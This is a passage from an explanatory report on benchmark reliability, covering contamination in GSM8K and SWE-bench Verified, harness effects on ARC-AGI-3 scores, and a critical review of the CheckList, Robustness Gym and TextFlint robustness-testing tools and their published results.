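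Accuracy would be expected to fall on reworded questions if models had seen GSM8K's exact wording, but there are other explanations for the fall. Human checkers agreed that two versions asked the same thing in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so faulty rewordings could account for part of it. The accuracy of a model's most common answer across the wordings also fell less than its average accuracy did, by at most 3.3 points, and rose for one model. If the models had mainly been reciting stored answers, they should have failed under most of the new wordings.

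Rewording a test problem may also fail to reveal contamination, because a model that has learned the solution may apply it to the new version. Changing the names and numbers is a stronger check than substituting synonyms because it makes the memorised answer wrong, though a memorised method would still work. Using new problems is a stronger check than either.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

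SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of whether a model can repair software. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem report in one of 12 public Python projects. The model receives the report and the code as it stood before the repair, and must change the code so that tests it can't see will pass. OpenAI published the benchmark in August 2024 after software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from an older version and removed faulty ones.

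These tasks and their repairs were already public. In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Moghaddam (2025) gave models only the problem report and asked which file contained the fault. This resembles the hypothesis-only test because the models had to answer without seeing the code. The highest accuracy was 76% on SWE-bench Verified and 53% on projects outside the benchmark. Some of that gap could come from familiarity with famous projects rather than memory of the tasks. Even then, a SWE-bench score would overstate how well a model handles a company's private code.

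OpenAI found more direct evidence of memorisation and stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an automated search in which GPT-5 received the full solution to each task and had up to 15 turns to prompt another model for memorised details without revealing too much of the solution. GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview each reproduced the original fix or exact details of the issue report for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when the prompt contained only the task's ID.

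OpenAI also audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, mostly in the tests:

- In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests demanded details of the code that a correct repair didn't need.
- In 18.8%, they checked for features that the report never mentioned.
- Another 5.1% had other faults.

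That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on the research group's own runs of the benchmark, labels it "Flawed" but gives an earlier, lower estimate of a 5 to 10% error rate.

A model that has memorized the original repair can pass even a faulty test. One task from Django, a widely used web framework, required a new setting called "edit_only", which the report didn't specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning on this task mentioned that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1. The model solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. Progress in the top score had slowed, with a rise from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that rise could therefore come from better memorization as well as better programming. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points came from memorization.

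A repair can also pass the tests without being good enough to use. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review AI-written repairs that had passed, and reported that the maintainers would reject many of them.

Rewording the reports would probably not have revealed the contamination, because a model that has learned what changed in Django 4.1 can identify the task from its content. Replacing the tasks has been difficult too. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder cases of memorised material. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, argues that every leaderboard should publish its audits, its leakage checks and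 a second score on any cleaner subset. The second score would at least show buyers how much of a model's lead depends on doubtful tasks.

### The software around the model

Another defence against contamination is to keep the test items secret. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, publishes some of its puzzles and tests commercial models on others, under agreements that the companies will not keep the data. It also compares scores on the two sets for signs that the hidden puzzles have leaked. Even when the items are secret, scores can depend on the software that connects the model to the test. On ARC Prize's newest benchmark, the choice of software has changed scores by tens of points.

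The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a benchmark of small games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a series of moves. People can solve all of the games. The score also depends on how many moves a player needs compared with a human baseline, so a player can finish a game and still get less than full marks.

In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games with the benchmark's official software. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to memory. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model therefore had a record of its recent moves but not of the plan behind them. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used a running summary instead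 of dropping old moves, as its own products do, the score rose to 38.3% and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize now reports results from two set-ups. The standard one gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The other uses the memory features that each developer built for its own models. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory features. Lowering the reasoning effort from maximum to low reduced the standard score to 17.5%. With OpenAI's memory features, the score was at least 96.7% at every level, even with reasoning switched off.

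The gap remained in November. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, a score that GPT-6.2 Astra reached with the set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The choice of set-up also affects which model scores higher. ARC Prize lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%, below GPT-6.2, but Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives it 79% on the standard set-up, almost nine points above GPT-6.2 Astra.

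The 100% score is the better measure of GPT-6.2 Astra's capability because it comes from the more favourable conditions. The memory features are part of ordinary products, and a person playing the same games would also remember the plan from one move to the next. However, the score measures the model together with those features, so it is weak evidence of how the model would do in software that lacks them.

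ARC Prize has a reasonable case for the standard figure. It wants to compare models under equal conditions, and it expects a truly general system to manage with a plain interface. Outside help can also let a model score well without the ability the test is supposed to measure. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6, with software that people had built by hand for one game, scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one. OpenAI's memory features, by contrast, contain no strategy for any game. Equal conditions also aren't necessarily neutral if some models were trained to rely on memory that the test removes.

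Scores should be compared only when they come from the same set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol's official score of 7.8% and GPT-6 Astra's best score of 99.9% come from different set-ups. Under ARC Prize's standard leaderboard conditions, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large. Software changes can also make scores on other benchmarks harder to compare. When Epoch AI upgraded its SWE-bench Verified software and its limits on how much text a model could use in February 2026, scores rose significantly for the models it retested.

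Altering the games would not show how the set-up affects the score, because every altered game would run through the same software. To measure that effect, the tester has to keep the games fixed and change the set-up, as ARC Prize did with GPT-6 Astra.

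## How TextFlint turns one test set into many

HANS tests for one suspected shortcut in one task. A developer with a model for restaurant reviews needs tests for a different task and may not know which weakness to look for. TextFlint automates much of this work by making altered copies of an ordinary test set, each with a particular kind of change, so the developer can see which changes lower the score. Two earlier tools, CheckList and Robustness Gym, already did parts of this.

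### CheckList and Robustness Gym

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, borrowed a practice from software engineering, where testers often check what a program does without looking at its code. Their tool, CheckList, gives the tester a list of abilities to examine, such as handling negation, names and the order of events. It offers three types of test:

- A minimum functionality test is a set of simple sentences with known answers. "The food is not poor" should come out as positive or neutral.
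- An invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the answer. If a tweet to an airline mentions San Jose, replacing it with Denver should leave the sentiment as it was.
- A directional expectation test makes a change with a predictable effect. Adding "You are lame" to a tweet should not make its sentiment more positive.

Invariance and directional tests compare two answers from the same model, so testers can run them on text that has no gold labels. For minimum functionality tests, testers use templates to generate many sentences. One template combines a negation, a positive verb and a thing to produce sentences such as "I didn't love the food" and "I can't say I like the flight".

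Ribeiro and colleagues used CheckList to test the sentiment analysis services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019. The table gives the share of cases each service failed.

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | invariance | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Place name changed | invariance | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
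| Insult added | directional | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |
| "The food is not poor" | minimum functionality | 18.8% | 54.2% | 29.4% |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't" | minimum functionality | 100.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |

Ribeiro and colleagues published a selection of tests with high failure rates, and the last two rows come from sentences built around a single difficulty, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary tweets. They still show how a benchmark can hide a weakness. A version of BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews, was right on 91.5% of the SST-2 items that contained a negation but failed 84.8% of the sentences of the kind in the last row.

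CheckList also helped people find faults they would otherwise have missed. Eighteen participants spent two hours testing a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Those given the list of abilities found 5.5, and those also given the templates found 6.2. Most of the benefit came from knowing what to test, while the templates mainly increased the number of cases per test, from 5 to 198. In a separate five-hour session, Microsoft's sentiment team found many previously unknown bugs in a service that it already tested extensively.

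A tester who wanted other kinds of test still had to combine several programs. Goel, Rajani and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Gym*, put four kinds into one tool:

- Subpopulations are parts of an existing test set, such as film reviews under 50 words.
- Transformations alter the items, for example by replacing words with synonyms.
- Attacks look for alterations that exploit a model's weaknesses. Adding "aaaabbbb" to the end of a review might change a model's verdict.
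- Evaluation sets are other collections of items, such as new film reviews in the style of a newspaper columnist.

Goel and colleagues tried the tool for three hours with a member of the team behind a commercial sentiment system at Salesforce. The team had worried about bias, but the system did no worse than average on texts with words for identity groups. Performance fell by up to 18% on certain topics, by 6% under typing errors and paraphrases, and by 5% on a public dataset. It fell significantly on 12 of the 172 subpopulations they checked. Some of these falls could be false alarms, so the team would need fresh data before trying to fix them.

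Gui and colleagues still saw gaps in existing tools, which tended to offer either changes that suit any task or changes for one task. Few of the tools' makers had asked people whether the altered sentences were acceptable, and the results gave little help in finding a model's weaknesses. In the published version of their paper, they also call Robustness Gym a simple aggregation of other tools and object that some of its functions require handwritten patterns. When they complain about the limited range of changes, they understate what CheckList can do, because its users can write tests for any task, as Ribeiro and colleagues did for pairs of questions. TextFlint's advantage is its large number of ready-made, task-specific changes.

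### One review through three layers

TextFlint has an input layer, a generation layer and a report layer. Suppose a restaurant test set contains the review "Tasty burgers, and crispy fries", and the model has to judge the opinion about the burgers. The gold label is positive.

The input layer loads the test set, in which this item consists of the sentence, the target "burgers" and the label. A configuration file names the task and lists the changes the tester wants. If TextFlint will also run the model, the tester writes a short piece of code to connect the two.

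In the generation layer, the program splits the review into words and identifies their parts of speech and grammatical roles. It can then transform the review into a new item with a known answer. TextFlint has 20 universal transformations, which suit most language tasks, and 60 task-specific ones across 12 tasks. The universal transformation Typos changes the review to "Tatsy burgers, and cripsy fries" and leaves the label unchanged.

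Transformations don't depend on the model under test, so the same altered items can test any number of models. Gui and colleagues published 6,903 ready-made test sets derived from 24 existing datasets. Testers can also chain transformations in thousands of combinations, for example by inserting an adverb and then swapping a name. A chain makes the test harder, but if the model fails, the tester can't tell from that result alone which change caused the failure.

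A subpopulation is a part of the test set, selected without changing any sentences. TextFlint originally offered four ways to select items: by length, by how well a language model predicts the text, by the presence of certain phrases, and by gender. For length, it selects the shortest fifth and the longest fifth, and a five-word review would almost certainly be in the shortest. As Goel and colleagues point out, subpopulations need little computing power because the tester can reuse the model's existing answers. A later project page, TextFlint's *Unified Multilingual Robustness Evaluation Toolkit for Natural Language Processing*, lists eight subpopulations and 13 tasks.

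The third generator is the attack recipe, which queries the model and searches for a change to the text that makes the model fail. TextFlint includes 16 of these recipes, based on an older tool called TextAttack.

Finally, the report layer compares the model's scores on the original and altered items and presents the results in charts and tables. In an example from Gui and colleagues, a BERT model that finds names in news text scored much lower when the text contained typing errors, spelling mistakes or text recognition errors, so they suggest running a spelling corrector on the input first. TextFlint can also alter training items in the same ways, so a developer can fine-tune the model on the kinds of input it handles badly.

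### Burgers, fries and service

Three of the task-specific transformations test whether a model matches each opinion to the thing it describes. Xing, Jin and colleagues (2020) introduced them in *Tasty Burgers, Soggy Fries*, using the same review as their example and always asking the model about the burgers.

| Version | Review | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Tasty burgers, and crispy fries | positive |
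| RevTgt (reverse the target) | Terrible burgers, but crispy fries | negative |
| RevNon (reverse the non-target) | Tasty burgers, but soggy fries | positive |
| AddDiff (add different opinions) | Tasty burgers, crispy fries, but poorest service ever! | positive |

To make the RevTgt version, the program starts from existing annotations that mark the opinion words about each item in the review. It looks up antonyms of "tasty" in WordNet, a database of word relations, and keeps only those with the same part of speech. If it finds no suitable antonym, it adds a negation, so "The menu changes seasonally" becomes "The menu does not change seasonally". It then changes "and" to "but", because the review's opinions of the burgers and the fries are now opposite.

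RevNon applies the same steps to everything else that the reviewer judged the same way as the target. Where the reviewer already held the opposite opinion, RevNon strengthens it, for example by changing "poor" to "extremely poor". AddDiff adds one to three remarks from across the dataset to the end of the review. These remarks are about things the review didn't mention, and their sentiment differs from the sentiment towards the target.

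The original test set can't show whether a model is judging the opinion of the target specifically. In 79.6% of its restaurant items, the reviewer felt the same way about everything mentioned, so a model could judge the sentence as a whole and still be right. Xing and colleagues found 122 unaltered items where the opinion of the target differed from the opinions of everything else mentioned. The best model they tested scored 86.7% on the full set but 63.9% on those items. The weakness therefore appears in sentences real customers wrote, although 122 items measure it only roughly.

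The three transformations expose different shortcuts. A model that always answers "positive" fails only the RevTgt version. A model that relies on the last opinion in the sentence gets the original right but fails all three altered versions. One that relies on the first opinion passes everything in the table, and the tester would have to ask about the fries to catch it. Typing errors such as "cripsy" would expose none of these models, provided they can still recognize the misspelled words.

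TextFlint can't apply every transformation to every item. For its restaurant tests, Gui and colleagues chose 847 items with obvious opinion words, so the results give little evidence of how models handle reviews that express an opinion indirectly, such as "We waited an hour for the bill". RevTgt and AddDiff each produced 847 altered items, but RevNon produced only 582, presumably because many reviews had no second opinion to reverse.

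### Changes at several levels of language

Gui and colleagues used linguistics to decide what to change. They sorted most of the transformations into four levels:

| Level | Transformation | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Morphology (the forms of words) | Keyboard | "word" → "worf" |
| | SwapLonger | "NLP" → "Natural Language Processing" |
| Word relations | SwapSyn | "He loves NLP" → "He likes NLP" |
| | SwapNum | "3 sisters" → "2 sisters" |
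| Syntax (how words form sentences) | DoubleDenial | "I love NLP" → "I don't hate NLP" |
| | InsertClause | "He loves NLP" → "He, who was born in China, loves NLP" |
| Pragmatics (how people use language in context) | TwitterType | "I love NLP" → the same sentence with a user name and a link |
| | RndShuffle | the sentences of a paragraph in random order |

The pragmatic changes draw on the rules that the philosopher Paul Grice said people normally follow in conversation. Speakers give as much information as the listener needs, say what they believe to be true, keep to the point and speak clearly. Listeners can usually cope when someone breaks one of these rules, so a competent model should too. For example, AddSum breaks the first rule by adding a plot summary when a review mentions a film.

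A few transformations fall outside the four levels because they target known tendencies of language models. One of them, Overlap, tests for the same word-overlap rule as HANS, using sentence pairs such as "The judges heard the actors resigned" and "The judges heard the actors".

The levels also help determine which tasks a change suits. Replacing "apple" with "imponderable" in "There is an apple on the desk" produces nonsense, but the new word is still a noun. The change is therefore acceptable for testing whether a model can label parts of speech, but useless for testing whether it can answer questions about the desk. Replacing a word with its antonym doesn't change the grammar but can reverse the sentiment.

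The levels are less useful for explaining why a model fails. TextFlint classifies RevTgt under syntax because it replaces one adjective with another in the same position. A model that fails may analyse the grammar correctly but still attach the opinion to the wrong food.

### Checks on the altered texts

An automatic rule can produce bad sentences, so TextFlint includes a validator with five measures of quality:

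- Perplexity measures how surprising the text is to GPT-2, an older language model. Garbled text usually gets a high value.
- The replacement ratio is the share of words that changed.
- Edit distance counts the small edits that separate the new text from the original.
- Semantic similarity compares the meanings of the two texts, as estimated by a program called Universal Sentence Encoder.
- BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many short sequences of words the two texts share.

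None of these measures directly checks whether the correct answer has changed. RevTgt, RevNon and Typos each replace two of the five words in the burger review, a replacement ratio of 40%, but only RevTgt changes the label. Perplexity also performed poorly in a related task. When Xing and colleagues used GPT-2's perplexity to pick suitable antonyms, its accuracy on a random sample was 38.4%, and they used parts of speech instead.

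Gui and colleagues also recruited human raters through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each transformation in each task, they randomly selected 100 pairs of original and altered texts. Three native speakers rated each text from 1 to 5 for grammaticality and for plausibility, meaning how natural, logical and meaningful the text was in context.

Average grammaticality fell from 3.95 to 3.83 and average plausibility from 3.85 to 3.79. The largest fall in grammaticality was 1.03 points, in restaurant and laptop reviews with simulated text-recognition errors, which damage the spelling on purpose. For a transformation that joins unrelated sentences, the published paper's table shows plausibility falling from 4.14 to 3.54, which is more than the 0.48 points the paper gives as the largest fall.

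Small differences in the ratings probably mean little, since some altered texts scored higher than their originals. But the ratings are reasonable evidence that most altered texts still read like ordinary language, so a developer whose model fails on them can't easily dismiss the test as gibberish.

### Whether the gold label still holds

The raters did not check whether the labels were still correct, and a natural, grammatical sentence can have the wrong label. "Terrible burgers, but crispy fries" would get the same ratings if a bug had left it labeled as positive.

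CrossCategory, a transformation for named entity recognition, shows the problem. It replaces a name with one from a different category, which TextFlint's source code takes from a stored list. Gui and colleagues give the example of "I love NLP" becoming "I love Shanghai". Keeping the old name's label would be wrong here, because Shanghai is a place. Using the new name's label works in this sentence but not in all of them. If "Leeds" becomes "Shanghai" in "Bolton lost at home to Leeds", a reader will take Shanghai for a football club, so the correct label is still organisation.

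The human ratings don't reflect this difficulty. Plausibility for CrossCategory fell from 3.48 to 3.44 and grammaticality from 3.41 to 3.32. Another transformation, SwapNamedEnt, replaces a name with another from the same category, according to TextFlint's documentation. It is safer because swapping one person's name for another's normally leaves the label correct.

SwapSyn is harder to judge because its labels are usually right. It replaces words with synonyms from WordNet or with words that a program treats as similar because they occur in similar contexts. Replacing "loves" with "likes" keeps a positive opinion positive. But a replacement can fit the wrong sense of a word that has several. Changing "The waiters were cool" to "The waiters were chilly" would turn praise into a complaint.

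Natural language inference is especially sensitive to such changes. Gui and colleagues illustrate an attack with the pair "Some rooms have balconies" and "All of the rooms have balconies", which is labeled contradiction. The attack changes "Some" to "Many", and the model's new answer, neutral, counts as a failure. Yet that answer is defensible, because if many rooms have balconies, all of them could. The original label is open to the same objection, since "some" doesn't rule out "all" either.

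People can disagree about whether even a deliberate rewording keeps the original meaning. DoubleDenial treats "I don't hate NLP" as equivalent to "I love NLP". CheckList accepted either positive or neutral for similar sentences, which seems fairer when a task has a neutral label.

Wrong labels usually make a model look less robust than it is. Suppose that a share v of the altered items have valid labels. The model gets a share a of those right, and on the invalid items its answer matches the stored label in a share b of cases. Then

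measured accuracy = v × a + (1 − v) × b

If a model scores 90% on both the original items and the valid altered items, the alterations haven't made it any worse. But if a fifth of the altered items have invalid labels and the model's answers match only 10% of those labels, its measured accuracy is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 10% = 74%, a drop of 16 percentage points caused entirely by the invalid labels.

The labels for RevTgt, RevNon and AddDiff have better support, because Xing and colleagues had two native speakers check the sentiment as well as the fluency. They accepted 95.2% of the restaurant items and 93.9% of the laptop items, and corrected the rest by hand. TextFlint generated its own items, so these figures don't apply to it exactly, but they suggest that wrong labels can explain only a small part of a large drop in score on these three transformations.

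Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) reported much higher rates of bad items in *Adversarial GLUE*, where they altered items from five tasks in the GLUE collection. They state in the abstract that around 90% of the altered items changed the meaning or misled human annotators. That figure includes the 60 to 80% of items that automatic filters removed before any human saw them, either because the items fooled only some of the three models used in the selection or because too many words had changed. An item that fools one model but not another may still be valid.

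Five raters then judged each remaining item, which stayed in the benchmark, AdvGLUE, only if at least four agreed on the original label. This check removed about 30 to 40% of the items because the raters disagreed, and another 20 to 30% because the label had changed. So more than half of the items they checked were unsuitable, even after the automatic filters. Wang and colleagues conclude that unfiltered items tend to make models seem less robust than they are, and they doubt that toolkits such as TextFlint can guarantee the quality of their altered items.

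Invalid items are probably less common among TextFlint's ordinary transformations. Wang and colleagues' figures come from automatic attacks, which search for changes that alter the model's answer. A change in meaning is likely to alter the answer, so the search favours invalid items. TextFlint applies its ordinary transformations without checking the model's answers, which avoids this bias.

On MultiNLI, raters also agreed more on items altered with typing errors (Typos) than on items altered with similar words (SwapSyn). Before filtering, agreement was 0.53 for Typos and 0.24 for SwapSyn, where 1 is perfect agreement. Readers can usually recover a misspelled word, but a near-synonym may leave them unsure what the sentence implies. This is a reason to trust results from Typos more than those from SwapSyn.

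Models still did poorly after the bad items were removed. ELECTRA, one of the strongest models in the study, averaged 93.2 on the ordinary GLUE tasks and 41.7 on AdvGLUE. DeBERTa did best on AdvGLUE, with 60.9. On the remaining items, a randomly chosen rater agreed with the majority 85 to 92% of the time, depending on the task. The AdvGLUE scores exaggerate how much typical changes hurt model performance, because most items entered the benchmark only if three models got them wrong. But the scores show that models can fail on altered items whose answers are clear to people.

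Checking the labels would have added little work, since TextFlint's raters were already reading 100 altered texts for each transformation and task. If Gui and colleagues had also asked the raters for the correct answers, they could have estimated the share of invalid labels to within about 6 percentage points, assuming a true share of 10%. Developers who use TextFlint can check a sample of their own altered items in the same way before they blame the model for a fall in its score.

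## What TextFlint measured, and which results hold up

In 2021, Gui and colleagues tested 95 models on altered copies of 24 datasets, covering 12 tasks. They ran more than 67,000 evaluations on models ranging from older systems with hand-designed features to BERT and its early successors. Almost all the models did worse on the altered items. The models are all long out of date now, so the results are mainly useful as evidence about this kind of test. Several of the headline claims don't match the paper's tables.

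### Large falls and small ones

The preprint gives detailed results for five tasks. The table below shows some of the averages, taken over eight models for natural language inference and ten for each of the other tasks.

| Task and score | Change to the test items | Original | Altered | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aspect-based sentiment, accuracy | RevTgt: reverse the opinion of the target | 86.83 | 31.16 | 55.67 |
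| Named entities, F1 | CrossCategory: insert a name from another category | 91.06 | 44.28 | 46.78 |
| | ConcatSent: join several sentences | 91.07 | 89.45 | 1.62 |
| Reading comprehension, exact match | AddSentDiverse: add a distracting sentence | 74.63 | 28.25 | 46.38 |
| | ModifyPos: move the answer within the passage | 75.31 | 74.42 | 0.89 |
| Natural language inference, accuracy | NumWord: change a number | 86.00 | 50.60 | 35.40 |
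| | SwapSyn: replace words with synonyms | 87.15 | 80.66 | 6.49 |

Some changes lowered scores only slightly, so altering a text doesn't always break a model trained on clean data. Joining unrelated sentences lowered the entity models' scores by less than 2 points, although human raters found the joined text clearly less plausible. CrossCategory hardly affected the ratings but lowered the models' scores by 47 points. How odd a text looks to people is therefore a poor guide to how well models will handle it.

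The largest drops in score came from changes that altered the correct answer or added misleading material. On RevTgt, seven of the ten sentiment models scored below 33%, the score expected from random guessing among three labels. Random errors should have left them near that level, so these models probably kept giving the old answer, either because the new opinion word didn't affect their output or because they relied on the rest of the review.

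Two versions of BERT scored almost the same on the ordinary restaurant reviews, 90.4% for BERT-base and 90.3% for BERT+aspect. When AddDiff added remarks about other things to the reviews, BERT-base fell to 56.0% and BERT+aspect to 81.6%. Gui and colleagues credit pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large body of text, and contrast BERT+aspect with a plain LSTM, an older kind of neural network, which fell from 84.4% to 44.6%. But TD-LSTM, a variant that reads the words on either side of the target separately, still scored 81.4% without BERT's pretraining. Giving a model clear information about the target seems to have mattered at least as much as pretraining.

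The CrossCategory result is harder to trust. All ten entity models scored between 41 and 47 on it, although their scores ranged from 44 to 73 on OOV, which inserts names the models are unlikely to have seen. The test items may be the reason such different models scored so similarly. Some of the stored labels are probably wrong, as in the earlier example where "Shanghai" replaces the name of a football club. The average drop of 27 points on OOV is better evidence of a weakness, because swapping in an unfamiliar name of the same kind shouldn't change the label.

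Gui and colleagues also conclude from the small effect of ConcatSent that universal changes may fail to reveal a task's core defects. But they classify ConcatSent as a change designed for named entities, so it is an odd example. Spelling errors, which are a universal change, lowered the same ten models' scores by 13.6 points on average, while misspelling only the names lowered them by 9.1. The inference results support the conclusion better, since substituting synonyms lowered scores much less than changing numbers did. In the one Chinese task, which is to split sentences into words, even the task-specific changes lowered scores by only 2 to 6 points.

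Differences between groups of unaltered items were small too. On MultiNLI, the eight inference models averaged 88.1% on the shortest fifth of the items and 85.3% on the longest fifth. They averaged 88.3% on items with a negation and 85.4% on items with a question. A user whose texts resemble MultiNLI should expect gaps of about 3 points between such groups. The 35-point drop on NumWord applies only to items where the answer depends on a number.

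The evidence on gender bias is weak. Replacing people's names with female names lowered accuracy by roughly 10% on both inference and coreference (working out which words refer to the same person or thing). Gui and colleagues suggest this happened because female names were missing from the training data. But their chart has no comparison with male replacements, and they report elsewhere that swapping names in general lowered inference scores. On unaltered MultiNLI items, the models scored 2 points higher on text with female pronouns than on text with male pronouns.

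### Three commercial systems

Gui and colleagues also tested the name-recognition services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft on CoNLL 2003, a benchmark of news text. The services' categories differ from the benchmark's, so the researchers scored only people, places and organisations. The table gives F1 scores before and after each change.

| Service | CrossCategory | OOV | SwapLonger (acronyms written out) | EntTypos (names misspelled) |
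|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 69.68 → 33.01 | 69.68 → 56.27 | 69.68 → 57.63 | 70.19 → 65.98 |
| Google | 59.14 → 28.30 | 59.14 → 48.53 | 59.14 → 53.40 | 62.41 → 50.87 |
| Microsoft | 82.69 → 43.37 | 82.69 → 60.18 | 82.69 → 52.51 | 83.42 → 78.47 |

Google's low starting score is partly due to how CoNLL 2003 labels names. Gui and colleagues read 100 items marked wrong and found many names that contained other names, as "Bank of England" contains "England". Google's service also marks the inner name, but CoNLL 2003 doesn't label it, so a reasonable answer counts as an error. Amazon's service recognised people accurately but confused places with organisations, which is easy to do in a sentence like "Bolton lost at home to Leeds".

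The table is therefore a poor basis for choosing a service. A customer who wants the inner names might prefer Google's output, even though it would score lower on the benchmark for including them. The drops in score are somewhat more informative, because the same labelling rules apply before and after the change, but they also depend on the starting score. Under CrossCategory, Microsoft lost more points than Google (39 against 31) but a smaller share of its starting score (48% against 52%).

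Gui and colleagues conclude that the services cope well with slight spelling errors. This fits the results for Amazon and Microsoft, which lost 4 and 5 points, but Google lost 11.5, twice what it lost when acronyms were written out in full.

### Did BERT lose more than half its accuracy?

In the preprint's abstract, Gui and colleagues report that BERT's accuracy fell by more than 50% on tasks such as aspect-based sentiment analysis, named entity recognition and natural language inference. They don't say whether they mean percentage points or a share of the starting score. The next table gives both figures for the change to the text that hurt BERT-base most on each task. For named entity recognition, it lists both the cased model, which distinguishes capital letters, and the uncased model, which ignores them.

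| Task | Change | BERT-base | Fall (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | RevTgt | 90.44 → 37.17 | 53.3 | 59% |
| Named entities, cased | CrossCategory | 91.42 → 44.42 | 47.0 | 51% |
| Named entities, uncased | CrossCategory | 90.40 → 47.19 | 43.2 | 48% |
| Inference | NumWord | 82.97 → 49.16 | 33.8 | 41% |

The claim holds for sentiment whether the drop is absolute or relative. For named entities, it holds only as a relative drop, only for the cased version, and for F1 instead of accuracy. It doesn't hold for inference, where BERT-base still scored 44.26%, a relative drop of 47%, even when Gui and colleagues both changed the numbers and swapped in synonyms.

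The preprint's inference results cover only one part of MultiNLI, so a larger drop could have occurred on another dataset, but later figures make that unlikely. *How Robust is GPT-3.5 to Predecessors?* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) lists TextFlint results for BERT-base on both parts of MultiNLI and on SNLI, and the largest relative drop is 44%. Reading comprehension would have been a better third example. When a distracting sentence was added to the passage, BERT's exact-match score fell from 79.25 to 27.93, a drop of more than 50 percentage points and more than half the original score.

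### Two changes at once

Gui and colleagues also tested unfamiliar names (OOV) and spelling errors, first separately and then together in the same text. They single out TENER, a name-recognition model, because its F1 fell by 45.56 points under the combination, more than the sum of the separate falls of 20.18 and 11.03. If that were right, testing one change at a time could seriously underestimate the damage from messy real text.

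The figure of 20.18 belongs to a different model. In the preprint's main table of entity results, TENER falls from 91.35 to 55.67 on OOV, and a model called Pooled-Flair falls from 91.88 to 71.70. The table of combinations gives Pooled-Flair's numbers to TENER, and six other models also have each other's OOV results. The starting scores help to show which table is right. TENER starts at about 91.35 in nearly every other test on this dataset, so 91.88 doesn't fit. With the main table's figure, the calculation becomes:

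separate falls: (91.35 − 55.67) + (91.33 − 80.30) = 35.68 + 11.03 = 46.71

combined fall: 91.04 − 45.48 = 45.56

The combination therefore lowered TENER's score by slightly less than the sum of the two separate drops. The same is true of the other nine models once each is matched with its own OOV result. Mixing up the rows doesn't affect the averages, which already cast doubt on the claim. On average, OOV lowered scores by 26.74 points and spelling errors by 13.55, a total of 40.29, while the combination lowered them by 32.24. Some overlap is to be expected, because both changes can make a model miss the same name, and the combined test counts that miss only once.

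The results mostly support a more modest claim, that two changes together make a harder test than either alone. Average F1 was 64.32 with unfamiliar names and 58.71 when spelling errors were added. Only ELMo did better under the combination than with unfamiliar names alone, but its combined score matches Flair's to the second decimal, so one of the two is probably a copying error. For inference, changing numbers lowered scores by 35.4 points on average, and adding synonyms increased the drop only to 37.7.

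### Retraining on altered reviews

Gui and colleagues also retrained the ten sentiment models on reviews that TextFlint had altered. They report that this significantly improved performance on all three kinds of altered review. But on AddDiff, BERT-base's macro-F1, which counts the three labels equally, fell from 47.23 to 28.84, even though its accuracy rose from 59.03% to 76.26%.

A model that gives every review the same label would get exactly these scores. Suppose there are n reviews and a share s of them has that label. The model predicts the label n times and is right sn times, and there are sn reviews with that gold label. The F1 formula then gives

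F1 for that label = 2sn / (n + sn) = 2s / (1 + s)

The model never predicts the other two labels, so their F1 is 0. Its accuracy is s, and the mean over three labels is

macro-F1 = 2s / (3 × (1 + s))

For s = 0.7626, this is 1.5252 / 5.2878 = 0.2884, or 28.84 on the scale of the table.

The formula also fits the retrained BERT-base on the other two changes, so the first match is probably not a coincidence. Its accuracy and macro-F1 were 78.52% and 29.32 on RevNon, and 16.76% and 9.57 on RevTgt. The simplest explanation is that it had learned to answer "positive" every time. That answer works on AddDiff and RevNon, which leave the target's label unchanged. On RevTgt, where most of the positive labels have become negative, its accuracy fell from 38.02% to 16.76%.

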